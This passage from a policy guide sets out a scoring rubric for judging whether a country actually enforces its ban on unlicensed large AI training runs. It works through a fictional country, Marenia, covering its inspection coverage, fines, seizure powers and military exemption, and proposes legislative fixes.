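| Statute in force | Published text, start date and regulations | The start date depends on a decree that no minister has signed |
| Companies and people covered | The definition of who can commit the offence | Only licence holders can commit it, so a secret laboratory cannot |
| Aggregation rule | The regulator's calculation for a run split between two sites | The count restarts with each new contract or subsidiary |
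| Penalties above the likely gain | An official estimate of what a forbidden run is worth; fines collected | A low fixed maximum, or large fines that nobody pays |
| Named authority | Its power to demand records; who can dismiss its head | It belongs to the ministry that funds the national laboratory |
| Trained staff and budget | Payroll, qualifications and actual spending | The investigators all have other full-time jobs |
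| Power to seize chips | The legal procedure and a record of a seizure or drill | Officials need the owner's consent |
| Jurisdiction over nationals abroad | The clause itself; requests for evidence sent to other countries | It applies only where training is also illegal locally |
| Exemptions for the state | A list of exempt bodies and the number of chips each holds | Exempt bodies can pass the exemption on to contractors |
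| Cases opened and concluded | A dated log of tips, inspections, charges and results | Activity rises just before a review, or all the defendants are small |

Each item earns two points for complete evidence, one for partial evidence, and none if the evidence is missing or shows that the item is a sham. As in FATF reviews, the country bears the burden of proof. The items on staff and cases form a practice score out of 4, and the other eight form a paper score out of 16. The assessor should not add the two scores together, because a country with perfect laws and no enforcement would then get 16 out of 20.

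A country can get full marks for cases without convicting anyone, because a new law may have no offenders yet. A regulator is doing its job if it follows up every tip, inspects the largest computing clusters and publishes the results, even when it finds no violations. It should log what happened to each lead and how long that took.

An assessor can still find some of the evidence if the government refuses them entry. Budgets, court registers and job advertisements are often public. If a regulator claims to have 40 engineers but has never advertised for one, the claim would need checking. Former employees can say whether inspectors arrived unannounced, and customs data give a rough count of imported chips.

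### Marenia's twelve investigators

Marenia, a fictional country, forbids training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP without a licence. The law has been in force for three years, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company can also be fined up to $500 million, but an unlicensed run would probably be worth $2 billion to it.

The country has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The army keeps 40,000 of them in one data centre, and the law exempts the army and its contractors. Five companies have 10,000 each, and 55 small sites share the remaining 10,000. Twelve investigators enforce the law on a budget of $3 million a year. They have made 24 inspections and received nine tips, but have not opened a case.

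| Item | Marenia's position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Statute in force | In force for three years, with regulations | 2 |
| Companies and people covered | Both | 2 |
| Aggregation rule | Adds up one company's work, but restarts if it sells the model | 1 |
| Penalties above the likely gain | Five years in prison; the fine is a quarter of the gain | 1 |
| Named authority | Independent office that can demand records | 2 |
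| Power to seize chips | Only after a conviction | 1 |
| Jurisdiction over nationals abroad | Yes | 2 |
| Exemptions for the state | The army and its contractors | 0 |
| **Paper score** | | **11 out of 16** |
| Trained staff and budget | Twelve qualified investigators, badly deployed | 1 |
| Cases opened and concluded | None, and no record of what happened to the tips | 0 |
| **Practice score** | | **1 out of 4** |

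Marenia's inspections provide little support for the claim that it has no cases because nobody has broken the law. Twenty-one of the 24 were at small sites, which have about 180 chips each and would need more than four years to reach 10^25 FLOP, longer than the law has existed. The other three were at three of the five large companies. If one of the five had carried out a forbidden run, inspectors would have had a 40 per cent chance of missing it, even if they overlooked nothing at the companies they visited.

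The office could improve its chance of catching a forbidden training run without hiring anyone. Such a run takes 29 days on 10,000 chips. With one visit a year shared among the five companies, an inspector has about a 1.6 per cent chance of arriving during the run. Using all eight of the office's yearly inspections on these companies would raise that to about 13 per cent. This is still low, so the office should also install meters that report continuously from all five sites.

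The five-year maximum sentence matters less than the law's other weaknesses. It is long enough to meet the usual minimum for extradition, and raising it to ten would do little to deter an executive who expects no investigation. The fine is a more serious problem because, by Becker's formula, a company that kept its model would still profit even if punishment were certain. Marenia should set the maximum fine at several times the gain and let courts order the model's deletion.

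The military exemption matters most because the army's 40,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a week, and no number of investigators could lawfully stop the training. Any of the five companies could also escape the limit by signing a defence contract. Parliament could fix this by applying the limit to the army and its contractors, with cleared inspectors to protect military secrets. If parliament refused, other governments should treat at least 40 per cent of Marenia's computing power as unregulated when deciding how many chips to sell it.

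Parliament could raise the paper score to 16 with a single bill amending the exemption, the fine, the aggregation rule and the seizure power. The practice score would stay at 1 until the investigators inspected the five companies and the army's data centre, followed up the nine tips and published the results.
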